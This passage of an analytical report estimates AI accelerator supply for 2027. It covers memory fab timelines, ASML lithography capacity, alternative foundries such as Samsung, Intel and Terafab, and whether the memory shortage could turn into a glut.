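| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | Increasing output | Full capacity by end of 2026 |
| SK hynix Yongin, first fab | Building | First of six cleanrooms in February 2027 |
| SK hynix Yongin, second fab | Approved | Construction from July 2027, first cleanroom in June 2029 |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | Building | Operation in 2028 |
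| Samsung P5 Fab 2, Pyeongtaek | Groundbreaking planned for July 2026 | Not announced |
| Micron, first Idaho fab | Building | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron, second Idaho fab | Early construction | Operation by end of 2028 |
| Micron, New York | Early construction | Supply from 2030 |

Companies have moved several of these dates earlier. SK hynix brought the first Yongin cleanroom forward by three months. In September 2025 Micron expected its first Idaho wafers in the second half of 2027, but by December it was aiming for mid-2027. Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, a blog post based on a Korean newspaper report, says Samsung brought the groundbreaking for P5 Fab 2 forward by about six months. It puts the cost of the two P5 fabs at more than 160 trillion won.

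Even if a cleanroom opens early, it takes months to make memory there and ship it in accelerators. If Yongin follows the same pace as M15X, its first wafers will start in June 2027, about four months after the cleanroom opens. HBM takes roughly half a year from wafer start to finished stack, and packaging and testing take another eight weeks, so the first accelerators with memory from Yongin would ship in about February 2028.

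HBM also needs stacking lines. SK hynix is building a packaging plant in Cheongju that should be in full operation by the end of 2027, according to TrendForce. TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026) reports that in August SK hynix approved 54.3 trillion won for two more fabs. But more than a third of that is for M17, which will make flash memory for storage and so won't help accelerator supply much.

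SK hynix will spend about 31 trillion won on the first Yongin fab by the end of 2030. That excludes equipment, which it will install only as demand requires. With an empty cleanroom ready, it can respond to new orders in about a year instead of three. An announced fab is therefore a much weaker commitment to supply than an installed production line.

Micron's spending plans have grown especially fast. In March, Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported that Micron would spend more than $25 billion in the financial year ending that autumn and over $10 billion more in the next. By the end of September, Micron expected to spend about $25 billion in the first half of the new financial year, and more in the second. 鲍 reports that most of the increase is for new fab buildings rather than equipment, so much of it can't add output before 2028.

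### The machines that make the chips

A new cleanroom can't produce chips without tools, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes EUV lithography machines. It also leads in immersion lithography, an older method that chipmakers use for less demanding layers. In July, ASML (2026) reported its capacity for 2026 and its expansion plans. The table assumes that each 30 per cent increase builds on the one before.

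| Machines per year | 2026 | 2027, planned | 2028, under study in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV | About 65 | About 85 | About 110 |
| Immersion | About 130 | About 170 | About 220 |

As a rough illustration, suppose an EUV machine can print 60,000 wafer layers a month and an N3 wafer needs 20 EUV layers. Each machine then supports 3,000 N3 wafers a month. All 65 machines would support 195,000, slightly more than TSMC's N3 capacity in late 2026. But TSMC also needs EUV machines for N2, and it has to share ASML's output with Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron. DRAM uses EUV on fewer layers. If a DRAM wafer needs five, one machine supports 12,000 DRAM wafers a month.

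These machines add to the ones already in use, so chip capacity would keep growing even if ASML's output stayed flat. But in October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML was looking for ways to expand further, mainly from 2028, and had started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

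ASML is also expanding its business in upgrades for machines customers already own. A faster machine can process more wafers in the same cleanroom space, which makes upgrades attractive while space is short.

In July TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company didn't foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion plans because it worked with toolmakers well in advance. But on the October call, a day after Fouquet's warning, he acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply. He reported no delays, and TSMC had just brought its Arizona date forward slightly, so the shortage probably hadn't held up the N3 fabs due in 2027. It could matter more for 2028, when several new logic and memory fabs will need tools at the same time.

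TSMC's early orders may protect it from a shortage of ASML's machines, but they don't increase the number ASML can make. If ASML can't meet all the demand, each machine that goes to TSMC is one that Samsung or Micron can't have.

### Can Samsung, Intel or Terafab help?

Samsung and Intel already have fabs, tools and working 2-nanometre-class processes. They could therefore supply wafers sooner than a new site could, if they can make large accelerator dies at a reasonable yield.

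Samsung's best-known outside customer at 2 nanometres is Tesla, which signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025. Later that year, the Korean press reported yields of 50 to 60 per cent for Samsung's process. Those figures were for phone-sized chips, and yields are far lower for large dies. If 60 per cent of 100 mm² dies are flawless and defects fall at random, fewer than 2 per cent of 800 mm² dies would be flawless. With the clustering assumed in the earlier yield example, about 6 per cent would be. Switching off faulty blocks would make many more dies usable. Samsung has also probably improved its process since those reports.

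Designers could reduce the problem by using smaller dies. A company might also have Samsung make its less demanding chips, such as network or support dies, and keep its TSMC wafers for compute dies. That would increase accelerator output without requiring Samsung to match TSMC on the hardest chips.

Intel uses its 18A process mainly for its own processors. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would have a chip made on 18A, but Intel hasn't shown that it can make large accelerator dies for customers in volume. In late 2025 Intel's finance chief said 18A yields were high enough to supply Intel's products but too low for its target profit margins, and might not reach normal industry levels until 2027. In the near term, Intel can probably help accelerator makers more with packaging than with wafers.

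Switching foundries also takes time, about five years by Wei's estimate. TSMC benefits if customers believe that estimate, and a company that already works with the other foundry may need less time. Samsung, for example, has made Tesla's chips since 2019, and Elon Musk has aimed for volume production of the AI6 around 2028, about three years after the contract. Nvidia or Google would have more to learn, and neither could replace many of its N3 dies with Samsung or Intel parts in 2027.

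Terafab is a chip manufacturing project started by Tesla and SpaceX, both of which Musk runs. Musk has talked about starting with 100,000 wafers a month. Based on the illustrative figures above, a plant of that size making N3-class chips would need about 33 EUV machines, half of ASML's output for 2026. It would also need experienced engineers and a working process, but neither company has run a leading-edge fab.

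Terafab may not become a rival to TSMC. In October TSMC was discussing whether it could use the project's capacity, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared plant, according to 郑. TSMC was separately considering sites in Texas. A deal could give TSMC money and land, but if construction started in 2027, the plant would be unlikely to produce many chips before 2029 or 2030.

### How many accelerators could 2027's supply allow?

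Figures from earlier sections give a rough answer for accelerators the size of Nvidia's Rubin, which has two large logic dies and 288 GB of HBM.

| Input | Assumptions for 2027 | Accelerators it allows |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 200,000 a month, 86% for AI products, 38 usable large dies per wafer, three per accelerator | 26 million |
| CoWoS | Average of 165,000 wafers a month at TSMC, 12 packages per wafer, 98% yield | 23 million |
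| HBM | 4.4 billion GB in 2026, plus a third | 20 million |

The third die in the N3 row stands for each accelerator's share of the CPUs and network chips in its rack. The HBM row uses SK hynix's forecast, as reported by TrendForce, that HBM will grow 33 per cent a year between 2025 and 2030. The calculation leaves out manufacturing lags, accelerators on N5 or N2, and packaging outside TSMC.

The estimate for HBM is the lowest of the three, which is consistent with Nvidia's interest in shorter stacks. But the three estimates are too close, and the assumptions too rough, to establish that memory will be the limit. If HBM supply grew by 60 per cent instead of 33, it would be enough for 24 million accelerators, and CoWoS would become the limit.

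Nvidia's B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100. Even if the 20 million accelerators were no faster than B200s, they would add the equivalent of more than 40 million H100s in a year. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 15 million H100s.

Supply has also grown fast compared with older forecasts. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that chip supply would allow a single training run on about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The total stock would have to be larger, because companies also need chips for other models and for serving users. But if manufacturers make 40 million or more H100-equivalents a year from 2027, the stock would pass 100 million well before 2030.

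### A shortage until 2030, or a glut?

The chipmakers expect the shortage to last. SK hynix says memory could remain scarce through 2030, according to Ganglani. Micron expects supply to be much tighter in its 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026, and can't see when supply and demand will balance. TSMC expects 2027 to be tighter than 2026. Wei thinks demand will be strong until 2029 or 2030 but isn't sure whether it will dip before then.

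All three companies benefit when customers believe these forecasts, but the forecast for 2027 doesn't depend on trusting the companies. Almost every fab that can add much output that year already exists or is nearly finished, so supply can't grow much faster than planned. Only a fall in demand could end the shortage quickly. Forecasts for 2029 are less certain, because the fabs approved in 2026 will be producing by then and nobody knows how much AI companies will want to buy.

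Memory shortages have often turned into gluts. When prices rise, every maker has a reason to expand, and the new fabs open together two or three years later. If demand has slowed by then, the makers keep producing, because most of their costs are fixed and even a low price brings in some cash. Prices can then fall much further than the size of the surplus suggests. SK hynix's operating profit fell from 20.8 trillion won in 2018 to 2.7 trillion in 2019. After another boom in 2021, the company made a large loss in 2023.

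Neither of those booms lasted much longer than two years. A shortage from 2025 to 2030 would be far longer than either.

Contracts are the best argument that this cycle will be different. 鲍 reports that Micron has signed 26 take-or-pay agreements, some running to 2031, with about $150 billion of sales still to deliver. Customers have backed them with $32 billion of financial commitments, mostly cash deposits, equal to about a fifth of the contracted sales. If AI revenue fell far short of expectations, a cloud company might still choose to lose its deposit rather than buy years of memory it couldn't use.

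Delaying tool orders would also limit a glut, but it wouldn't remove capacity already installed. Suppose memory makers expand supply by 30 per cent in 2028 and demand grows by only 10 per cent. The makers would have 18 per cent more memory than buyers wanted, even if they cancelled every tool order for the following year.

Investors were already worried in October 2026, and SK hynix had postponed a stock market listing of its US subsidiary Solidigm. Ganglani also cites a Bank of Korea estimate that South Korea's exports could be as much as $100 billion lower than previously forecast if large US technology companies cut their spending on infrastructure. These are signs of fear rather than of falling orders. But if customers keep ordering until they run out of money or places to put their chips, orders won't fall early enough to warn that the shortage is ending.

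A fall in AI demand would affect ordinary memory too, because the trade ratio also applies when makers move wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM. Moving half of HBM's wafers back would raise the supply of ordinary memory by about 14 per cent without any new fabs.
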